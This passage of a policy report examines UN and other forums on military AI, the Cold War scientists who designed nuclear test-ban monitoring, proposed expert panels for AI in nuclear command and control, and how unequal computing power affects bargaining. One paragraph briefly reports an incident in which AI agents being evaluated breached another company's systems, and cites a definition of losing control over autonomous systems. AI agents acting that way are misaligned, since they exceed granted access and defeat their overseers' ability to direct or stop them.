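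The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies the technology and helps governments understand it. It published a briefing note to help states prepare their views for the Secretary-General's report, and two of its researchers were among the 18 speakers. On the last day of the meeting, it launched a permanent centre on AI, peace and security for research, dialogue and training. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October that the centre had received money from all five nuclear-weapon states, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States has therefore helped pay for UN research on military AI while refusing to attend UN talks on it. Research is probably easier for states to support because it involves no votes and cannot turn into a treaty.

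UNIDIR's centre then announced a forum for people from every relevant sector, starting on 22 October, and consultations on voluntary guidelines for industry. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do but more specific about the problem. He said that AI is entering warning, intelligence and reconnaissance bit by bit, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

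The International Committee of the Red Cross explains how the laws of war apply to new weapons. Military lawyers take its interpretations seriously, but states don't have to accept them. One of its legal advisers was due to introduce the session on how armed forces deploy and use AI, which also dealt with the role of human operators.

The three organisations can help a small foreign ministry prepare for a negotiation it would otherwise only observe. They cannot adopt a rule, inspect a command post or make a government answer a question. No treaty gives them the kind of access to military software that the International Atomic Energy Agency has to civilian nuclear plants.

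### From "informal exchanges" to a "structured dialogue"

South Korea and the Netherlands brought a third resolution to the First Committee in October 2026, and the committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. That sounds more organised than informal exchanges, but many states had proposed an open-ended working group in June.

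The First Committee voted on the new process three weeks before the review conference that would decide the future of the autonomous weapons talks, so states did not know whether those talks would continue. They did continue, with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, and diplomats now have to attend both processes.

The role of scientists and companies depends largely on whether the dialogue keeps the "full participation" they had in June. The UN's cybersecurity talks offer a narrower model. An open-ended working group there finished in 2025 with a report that every state accepted, and a permanent body will continue its work by consensus. Iran told the First Committee, approvingly, that outside organisations will attend that body "on a non objection basis" and in a consultative role. A government could then object to a critic's attendance, much as Russia tried to limit the European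 Union's speaking time in Geneva.

The word "responsible" may also cause trouble. Mexico supported the 2025 resolution but objected that it defined responsible use before other states could discuss the meaning. Russia, Iran and Mexico agree on very little about nuclear weapons, yet all three made some version of this complaint. An open meeting does not fully address it, because the Netherlands and South Korea still draft the text.

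### Whether an open door is enough

Just Security's article argues that the UN process can be universal without the United States, because a forum is universal if every state can attend, even if some do not. The June meeting was universal by this standard, but the military AI summits were not, because their organisers did not invite Russia.

One objection is that a discussion of military AI without the United States, which leads in the technology, lacks its most important participant. A resulting rule would not bind the technology's largest user, and other governments might hesitate to restrain their own forces while American forces remained unrestricted. Just Security concedes that the American absence would weaken the claim to universality.

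Both points can be right, as in the earlier example of nuclear-armed states that choose not to attend. The United States cannot reasonably decline an invitation and then complain that nobody consulted it, but a rule made through a fair procedure can still be ineffective.

Russia told the Geneva meeting that a dialogue must engage all the big powers. This version of universality is harder to defend, because it lets any one of them discredit a process by staying away. If the process also requires consensus, a big power that takes part can block a text.

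Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might bring the United States back, since it and Russia would know that they could prevent any outcome they disliked. There is some evidence for this. On the day the United States voted against the military AI resolution in committee, it joined the consensus on the new cybersecurity body, and it sends large teams to the autonomous weapons talks, where it can block decisions. But it also opposed discussing emerging technologies in the Disarmament Commission, where it could have blocked any recommendation, and it stayed away in June, when there was nothing to block. It seems to object to the UN dealing with AI at all, so other states might give up majority voting and still not bring it back.

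Ong suggests taking the issue to defence ministries instead. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, several countries launched an initiative on protecting undersea infrastructure in 2026, a year after they began discussing the subject there. Similar talks could start with practical cooperation, such as testing, among governments that already want it. They might suit the United States, which says it is willing to talk outside the UN. They would suit Chile or Kenya less well, because like-minded defence ministries would choose the topics and could leave out anyone who wanted limits.

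### The cost of so many forums

An open door is also of limited use to a government that has nobody to send through it. The main multilateral meetings of 2026 that dealt with military AI, or could have, filled much of the year:

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Place | Could one state block a text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Military AI summit | A Coruña | No |
| 27 April–22 May | Non-Proliferation Treaty review | New York | Yes |
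| 15–17 June | UN informal exchanges | Geneva | No text |
| 18–19 June | UNIDIR conference on AI, security and ethics | Geneva | No text |
| Early September | Autonomous weapons experts | Geneva | Yes |
| October | General Assembly's First Committee | New York | No |
| 16–21 November | Conventional weapons review | Geneva | Yes |
| Week ending 4 December | Ban-treaty review | New York | No |

A diplomat who attended all of them would have spent roughly twelve weeks in meetings. The same person might also have to follow UN talks on cybersecurity, outer space and biological weapons. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" and says that states of all sizes already struggle to take part properly. The United States and a small island state may both miss a meeting in Geneva, but cost would explain only the island state's absence.

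Just Security would prefer one universal UN forum as the main venue. That would help small delegations, and the sponsors could help them further by holding sessions back to back, as UNIDIR did in June, or by allowing statements by video. But if the single forum worked by consensus, a proposal blocked there would have no second chance elsewhere. Human control, for example, was dropped from the Non-Proliferation Treaty text in May but included in the ban-treaty declaration in December. Small states would do better to merge forums only where a majority can decide or where, as in June, the meeting takes no decisions.

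## Scientists in the drafting: the test-ban experts and today's panels

The scientists who spoke at the UN's June 2026 meeting could only inform diplomats. During the Cold War, seismologists went further and designed much of the system that now monitors the ban on nuclear tests.

Scientists have worked on arms control as campaigners, who try to change what governments want; as advisers, who explain the evidence to governments; and as designers of verification, who work out how states can check on one another. The same person may do all three, but unlike campaigners, who need only an audience, designers need data, money and years of cooperation from governments.

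### Campaigners and the Pugwash meetings

In the 1950s scientists campaigned both for and against nuclear testing. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued atmospheric tests would cause more cancer deaths. Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both claims could have been true, because the two men mainly disagreed about whether the weapons were worth the deaths.

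The Pugwash meetings, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs. They attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. Three months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven inspections. The scientists' proposal did not resolve that disagreement, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

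### The conference of experts, 1958

Governments had already tried a more official approach in July and August 1958, when experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives the most detailed account of the experts' work.

Underground tests were the main difficulty, because earthquakes shake the ground too. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). Their main method for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes used the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move up at every station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them.

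The number of stations depended on how small a test they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more. The British suggested 160 to 170, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on the British plan.

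This left between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts could not resolve this disagreement, which was not really a question for seismologists.

The technical agreement did not last either. In January 1959 the United States reported that new data showed the system would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero.

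Part of the error lay in converting the magnitude of a tremor, *m*, into the yield of an explosion in kilotons, *Y*. The right formula depends on the rock. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and later research changed what that limit meant:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960: *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 19 kilotons |
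| Nevada test site, published 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 10.6 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed limit would therefore have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States, and neither government knew it. Soviet scientists gave a clue at the time when they reported that 660 tons of TNT had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton American test. The American physicist Albert Latter did not accept this because the scientists had supplied no confirming details.

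A second group of experts met in late 1959 but could not agree on a joint statement, so the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached their own views. Government-appointed scientists can evidently split along national lines, just as diplomats do. Richards and Zavales blame the question the scientists were given as much as the scientists themselves. Experts can estimate how many tests a network would miss, but governments kept asking them to decide whether that number was acceptable, which is a political judgement.

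By the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. By then the treaty had been in force for years without limiting underground tests, and states went on to conduct more than 1,500 of them. Better estimates might not have produced a full ban, since powerful people in both countries wanted to keep testing, but the poor estimates gave opponents a respectable reason to refuse one.

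### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after a Geneva meeting in 1973 that occasional gatherings of experts would achieve nothing, according to a former member of the Group of Scientific Experts (Console 2025, in *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed a continuing body, and the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group on 22 July 1976.

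Governments named the group's members. Experts from 21 member states of the conference, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, attended at least one of the first four sessions, as did experts from six invited countries. Both of the group's chairmen came from Sweden, and its scientific secretary came from Norway.

In 1978 the group outlined a network of more than 50 seismic stations that would send readings to international data centres. It then tried out the idea in three global tests.

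| Test | Scale | What the experts tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, 3 data centres | Sharing basic readings, such as when a wave arrived | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, 4 data centres | Sharing full recordings of the waves as well | The system should have only one data centre |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries by the end, 1 data centre | Running a complete prototype with daily bulletins | The treaty's organisation took over the software |

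When states began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, much of the technical work was therefore already done. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic. Negotiators based the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on the third test and made only slight changes to the group's proposal for the 120 auxiliary ones. The idea of a single data centre also came from the group. The plans for the other 151 stations, which listen for sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material, came from a separate team of experts during the negotiations.

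These details come from *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian institute where all three worked. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary, so the history may overstate the group's influence, but the network and the software are hard to explain without that influence.

States kept several decisions for themselves. The data centre lists events and can flag those that do not look natural, but only governments may declare that an event was a nuclear test. An inspection needs 30 votes in a 51-member council. This political majority replaces the automatic inspections and the veto of 1958.

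States did some bargaining even over where to put the monitoring stations. In January 1996 Russia objected that the network would monitor its Arctic test site better than the American one in Nevada. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on a new primary station in Nevada and an upgraded one in Kazakhstan, near China's test site. China also wanted another underwater listening station north of Norway, which Russia refused. Norway broke the deadlock by offering a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen.

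Politics also affected how fast the group worked. Soviet experts had moved cautiously until 1986, when their government, under Mikhail Gorbachev, began to support fuller exchanges of data. All five nuclear-weapon states kept testing while the group existed, and a government that wanted to delay a ban could always say that the experts were still working. Good verification did not guarantee ratification either. Corden points out that the US Senate also had to consider whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests.

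The group is the best evidence so far that outsiders add substance, since Swedish and Norwegian scientists helped shape a treaty about weapons their countries did not have. But they worked inside an official process that the nuclear powers had joined, and Norway could offer rock that was unusually good for recording Soviet explosions.

### Today's panels

No current body on AI or nuclear weapons has a comparable connection to a negotiation.

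| Body | Subject | Who chose the members | Power over a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Detecting nuclear tests | Participating governments | Negotiators had to consider its work |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Civilian AI | The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them | None |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | What a nuclear war would do to people and the environment | The Secretary-General | None; its report is due in 2027 |
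| Ban treaty's Scientific Advisory Group | Nuclear weapons, their risks and effects | Parties to the treaty | Advises the parties |
| GC REAIM | Military AI | A Dutch government initiative | Wrote its own report, which governments may ignore |

The UN's AI panel has the broadest expertise. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, campaign groups, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, and serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A July 2025 draft of the General Assembly resolution limited the panel's work to "the non-military domain", and the final mandate kept that limit.

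Even so, some of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's work is relevant to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is more precise than anything in the Lima statement or resolution 80/23, and diplomats could borrow it without changing the panel's mandate.

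The panel on nuclear war studies what happens after the weapons explode, so its work largely excludes software that might contribute to a launch. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel. The scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons could examine AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a nuclear risk, but they report to the treaty's members, and every nuclear-armed state rejects the treaty.

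GC REAIM came closest to the subject by calling for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. Former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun chaired it, and the 17 other commissioners included prominent computer scientists. The five who formed the drafting committee, however, came from law, political science and philosophy. That mix of fields suits a report on principles better than one on how to test a warning system. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state among the six whose government ministries commented on the drafts.

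In November 2025 the First Committee also recommended creating a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025). The group's title suggests it would focus on checking that states have given up weapons. That leaves no intergovernmental scientific body with a specific mandate to assess AI in NC3, and the UN panel best equipped to study AI may not study military uses.

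### Questions that need technical expertise

Suppose a government says that its warning software mistakes a harmless signal for an attack only once in 100,000 times. If the software examines 10,000 harmless signals a year, it will raise a false alarm about once a decade. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the software would never miss one. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

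*0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent*

An officer who knows only that the software is right 99.999 per cent of the time might trust the alarm, but seeing this calculation would lead them to look for other evidence first.

Testing the government's figure is harder still. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the software must classify about 300,000 independent harmless signals without a mistake. At 10,000 signals a year, that is 30 years of records, and a major software update could make the earlier results irrelevant. Nobody can measure on real data how often the software would miss a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Experts could say how far simulations can substitute for real data, but governments would have to decide whether one false alarm a decade is tolerable.

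Scientists could help measure "human control" in a similar way, by designing an exercise and reporting the results. Testers would give officers false warnings and count how many they reject before time runs out. If officers rejected 95 of 100 when they had ten minutes but only 40 when they had two, a rule that merely required an officer to approve each warning would not address the main problem, which is too little time to decide.

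Human review can also remove correct information. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear device of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine. Norway's automatic system detected the explosion, but an analyst thought the signal too poor to include in the final bulletin. Ringdal and colleagues discovered this after a newspaper revealed the explosion in 1992. Exercises should therefore include some true warnings that look doubtful.

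### Objections to a formal role

Critics can fairly say that expertise is concentrated in a few countries. Only four countries hosted data centres in the 1991 test, and the United States paid about $30 million a year for the single centre that followed. AI has the same problem. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, report that some technical experts never hear about official calls for their views. Organisations in developing countries often lack the staff to respond to these calls, and contributors cannot easily tell whether their advice changed anything.

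Without a shared body, poorer countries would depend more on what the richest countries told them. The test-ban group let experts from many countries work with the same data, and richer participants helped others to join. The UN's AI panel includes members from Senegal, Uganda and Pakistan, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. A panel on NC3 could also include experts from poorer countries, and pay for the time and travel of those whose employers cannot spare them.

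Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a change to warning software sends no physical signal abroad. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the country responsible wants to share data. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a comparison with American and Soviet records after the Cold War showed that Norway's instruments had registered all of the two countries' tests.

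Outside experts could still develop tests on unclassified imitations of a warning system, and governments could then run those tests on the real systems. A partial precedent dates from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear explosion at their own test sites to settle a dispute about whether Soviet tests exceeded an agreed limit. Both countries could check the instruments, but if the software is secret, outsiders would have to trust the government's report of the results.

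Experts are also unelected, and the public cannot remove them. This is a good reason not to let them decide what risk is acceptable, as the 1958 experience suggests, but a weaker reason to exclude them from measuring it. They could publish their methods, funding and disagreements, and leave the decision to governments.

How to choose the scientists is less obvious. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a balance between keeping scientists free from political influence and giving governments advice that fits political realities. Governments are more likely to use a panel's results if they appoint its members, but those members may defend national positions and be less frank than independent ones. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the UN's AI panel partly because of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen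 it.

For AI in NC3, it is probably better for governments to appoint the experts, because nuclear-armed states are unlikely to discuss their systems with people they did not choose. They might accept a group with a narrow task, such as agreeing on test methods and a format for reporting results. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the seismic group while both were still testing weapons, since taking part did not oblige them to stop. A deadline for each report would make it harder for states to use the group as an excuse for delay.

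### Companies as a separate interest

Companies have much of the knowledge such a group would need, including how their models fail and what changes in an update. But a firm that sells AI to armed forces gains from a lenient test, or from a strict one that only its own product can pass. Its engineers may be excellent scientists, but counting them simply as members of the "technical community" hides their employer's stake in the group's conclusions.

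The seismic experts kept the two roles apart fairly well. An American contractor, SAIC, developed the processing software for the prototype data centre, using a method invented by Norwegian scientists. Governments ran the global test, and the treaty's organisation later received the software and its documentation. The contractor had no say in what would count as a violation.

AI companies would be harder to keep in that position, because they often own the models and can refuse to show how the models work. A government could refuse to buy a system unless testers are given access to it. The expert group could then question the company's engineers and publish the engineers' objections, while members without a financial interest wrote the findings.

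## Unequal computing power and bargaining power

The companies whose engineers could help to test military AI also own most of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in the United States. A government with plenty of compute may get more of what it wants in talks on military AI, partly because it can do well without any rules. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. It is harder to show that compute also shapes rules on military AI, and the case looks weakest for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

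### Who has the compute

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to give the most recent estimate of where AI chips have ended up. It estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added between 2022 and October 2026 went to the United States. About 10 per cent went to China, including chips that China made itself.

Other counts use different methods but put the United States just as far ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 large systems. As of March 2025, those in the United States had the computing power of 850,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023), those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) attributes 67 per cent of the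 power capacity of AI data centres in 2024 to the United States, and about 14 per cent to Texas alone.

A cloud region is a cluster of data centres where customers can rent computing power. The Oxford study *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that in October 2023 six large American and Chinese providers had regions with AI chips in 30 countries. A later Oxford study added three European providers and found 132 such regions in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

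| What researchers counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that reached each country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power that companies own | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips | 2025 | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 |

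The cloud figures make China look almost level with the United States because a region with a few old chips counts as much as one with thousands of new ones. In the 2023 census, China led by 27 regions to 22. But customers could rent an H100 in eight American regions, one Dutch region and no Chinese regions.

The supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the dataset's figures for China as lower bounds because China reveals little about its systems.

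The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and leave out smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million. The smuggled chips would therefore add about three percentage points to China's share.

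Customs records have gaps too. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Computing power can also be located in one country but owned or used by companies from another. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries without breaking American rules. Outside the United States, American companies operate 48 per cent of data-centre projects by investment value, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 projects. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that a local headquarters or plant does not prove that a government controls what happens there.

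All these shares could change quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held for long, the latest year's chips would make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. None of the counts shows how much computing power a country's armed forces can use, which is a more serious gap for this report.

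### Nuclear weapons and compute do not coincide

The table below sorts states by whether they have nuclear weapons and whether they hosted good AI chips. A state counts as hosting good chips if it had at least one public cloud region with Nvidia's A100 or H100 in the 2023 Oxford census.

| | A100 or H100 chips in a public cloud region | Only older chips, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed | China, France, India, Israel, United Kingdom, United States | North Korea, Pakistan, Russia |
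| No nuclear weapons | Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | The other 174 UN members, including Brazil, Chile and Mexico (older chips) and Austria and Kenya (none) |

A state in the right-hand column may still have AI chips, because the census left out private and government clusters and every Russian provider. Russia certainly has some. It is fairly safe to infer that Pakistan and North Korea have little compute, because the leading supercomputer of March 2025 contained about $7 billion of hardware, which neither could easily afford, and sanctions stop North Korea from buying advanced chips legally.

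The threshold is also low, so it puts France, with one suitable cloud region, in the same category as the United States, with 18 or more. If the test were 5 per cent of the world's compute, probably only the United States and China would pass, so no non-nuclear state would qualify. The census is three years old. The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips in its cloud regions then but has since announced very large data centres.

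The ten non-nuclear states with good chips may be able to use their compute to bargain on behalf of the 174 without them, but most have shown little wish to use it against the nuclear powers. Eight of the ten rely on American nuclear weapons, and all of these except Australia abstained on resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Ireland, which belongs to no nuclear alliance, co-sponsored the resolution.

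### From chips to concessions

Compute could give a government a better outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. A state with plenty of compute can keep building military AI and expect to stay ahead, so it loses little by leaving the talks. American behaviour seems to fit this, since the United States stayed away from the UN's June 2026 meeting and reportedly helped remove safeguards from the autonomous weapons text.

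The voting record fits this explanation less well. The United States already had a huge lead in compute when it voted for the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI, and it opposed the 2025 resolution only after a change of president. China has more compute than any country except the United States and voted for the 2025 resolution, while Russia has far less and voted against it. A good outside option may explain part of American policy, but these votes are weak evidence that it does.

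Expertise is another possible advantage. People who train and run large models learn how the models fail and can suggest tests that would catch the failures. Most of these people work for companies. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of known AI supercomputing rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir have joined an innovation corps in the US Army. A government with such firms at home can presumably get better advice before it proposes a text. But legal drafting was reportedly the skill that mattered most in Geneva in September, and Russia brought about as many lawyers as the United States.

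Control over chips and cloud services is the best-documented source of power. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that the current chip shortage gives the United States even more leverage. The United States could also regulate chips already in other countries through the companies that run data centres there.

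However, some chips still get past the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. The United States clearly could use chips as leverage in these negotiations, but there is no well-known case of a government trading them for a concession on military AI.

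Vili Lehdonvirta, who led the Oxford census, has compared countries that produce compute to countries that produce oil. The comparison fits cloud services, which a provider can cut off, better than it fits chips, which keep working for years after delivery.

Some of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain belong to places without nuclear weapons. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the chips themselves. The Netherlands launched the military AI summits, though probably more because of its long interest in international law than because of ASML. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it has no vote in the General Assembly.

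States that merely host data centres gain some power too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that these states are better placed to impose rules on AI, for example by checking compliance when a customer's data and algorithms arrive. This would help little with a warning system that an army runs on its own computers.

Finally, a state can deploy AI before any rules exist and then demand concessions for giving it up. States have gained from moving early before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a special status to states that tested a bomb before 1967, and governments found it easier to ban blinding lasers, which no army relied on, than landmines. Israel had already used two AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, to find targets before the summits called for testing such tools. But early deployment does not always require much domestic computing power. Ukraine hosted no cloud region in the 2023 census,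 yet its forces use AI-guided drones.

### A bargaining example

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out how two parties would divide the value of an agreement. Call that value *V*, the parties' outside options *a* and *b*, and their shares *x* and *y*. In Nash's solution, the parties choose the shares that make this product as large as possible:

*(x − a) × (y − b), where x + y = V*

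Each bracket is what one party gains by agreeing. The two gains have a fixed sum, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each party gets its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds:

*x = a + (V − a − b) ÷ 2*

Nash showed that an equal split of the gains is the only solution that wastes nothing, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the units each party uses to measure value, and stays the same if the parties remove options they would not have chosen.

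Suppose a state with a lot of compute and a state with little are negotiating limits on military AI, and an agreement is worth 10 to them in total. Without one, the stronger state would get 6 from developing its systems freely and the weaker state would get 1. The agreement therefore adds 3, and each state gains 1.5, which leaves them with 7.5 and 2.5. The product of their gains is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, compared with 1 × 2 = 2 for a split of 7 and 3, though that split may look fairer.

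| Situation | Outside options | What agreement adds | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 and 1 | 3 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| Accident risk hurts the stronger state | 4 and 1 | 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| The weaker state gets compute of its own | 6 and 3 | 1 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| The stronger state cuts off the weaker one's chips | 6 and 0 | 4 | 8 and 2 |
| Accident risk hurts both states equally | 4 and −1 | 7 | 7.5 and 2.5 |

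If unregulated AI brings a 20 per cent chance of an accident in which the stronger state would lose 10, that state's outside option falls from 6 to 4. The weaker state then gets 3.5 instead of 2.5. It would also get 3.5 if its own outside option rose to 3 while the stronger state's stayed at 6, but that agreement would be much more fragile. It would add only 1 in total, so modest negotiation or inspection costs could make both states prefer no deal.

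The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes something close to the third row. It argues that states outside the United States and China should pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, because others can ignore rules without fallback capacity behind them. Renting would be cheaper, and the World Bank stresses that countries can easily trade compute across borders. But the Bank also estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of cloud exports, and renting from American companies does little to improve a state's outside option in talks with the United States.

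The last row of the table is the most relevant to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear accident could harm both states. If the risk lowers both outside options by 2, an agreement becomes far more valuable, but the shares stay at 7.5 and 2.5 because they depend only on the difference between the outside options. If the weaker state would suffer more, perhaps because it imports its food and its people would starve in a nuclear winter, its share shrinks. With outside options of 4 and −3, it gets 1.5.

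That result is a problem for the legitimacy of the rules. Under the all-affected principle, people with a great deal to lose have a strong claim to be heard, but in this kind of bargaining, having more to lose makes a party weaker. The weaker state would still have a reason to accept 1.5, since −3 is worse, but that reason is based on outcomes and does not show that the terms are fair.

### What the example leaves out

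The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what an agreement on military AI would be worth. The formula also assumes that each state knows the other's outside options and can trust it to keep the deal, but neither assumption holds for secret software inside a command post.

It also assumes that the parties are equally good at bargaining. If better lawyers and engineers won the stronger state 60 per cent of the gains, the shares in the first row would be 7.8 and 2.2. This small change suggests that expertise matters less than outside options when the gains from an agreement are small.

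The parties also need something they can divide. They could share out testing duties or spending limits, but they could hardly agree on what percentage of a launch decision a machine may make.

The example's biggest omission is probably the many other parties in real talks, who can form coalitions. The forum's rules also affect who needs whose consent. In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a text without the United States, however much compute it has. In the 1960s, non-nuclear states won changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the superpowers needed their signatures and votes. The example assumes that the parties need each other in this way, but the nuclear-armed states could reach an agreement on NC3 among themselves without needing anyone else.

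### Why compute may matter less for NC3

A lead in compute is worth most when the rules concern something that takes a lot of it. Much of the software in NC3 probably does not. Suppose that a program for classifying radar and infrared signals has 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learns from 10 billion pieces of data. By a common rule of thumb, the training takes:

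*6 × 100 million × 10 billion = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations*

One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a single chip would finish in just over four hours. The real programs are secret and may be larger, but Pakistan could afford many times this much computing power. Warning satellites and records of nuclear attacks to learn from would be much harder to get, and more chips would not help with either.

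The cost of a given AI capability is also falling fast, as chips and training methods improve. A rough formula shows how long a poorer state must wait before it can afford what the leader has now:

*years of delay = log (leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log (yearly fall in cost)*

A state with a hundredth of the leader's budget must wait two years to afford what the leader can afford now if costs fall tenfold a year, and about four years if they fall threefold. These delays are short by the standards of arms control, since the talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted twelve years.

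Lower costs help most where a system only has to be good enough. A warning program that can tell a missile from sunlight on clouds works just as well if another country has a better one. In a contest such as cyber operations, a state that catches up with last year's capability may still lose to a rival that has this year's.

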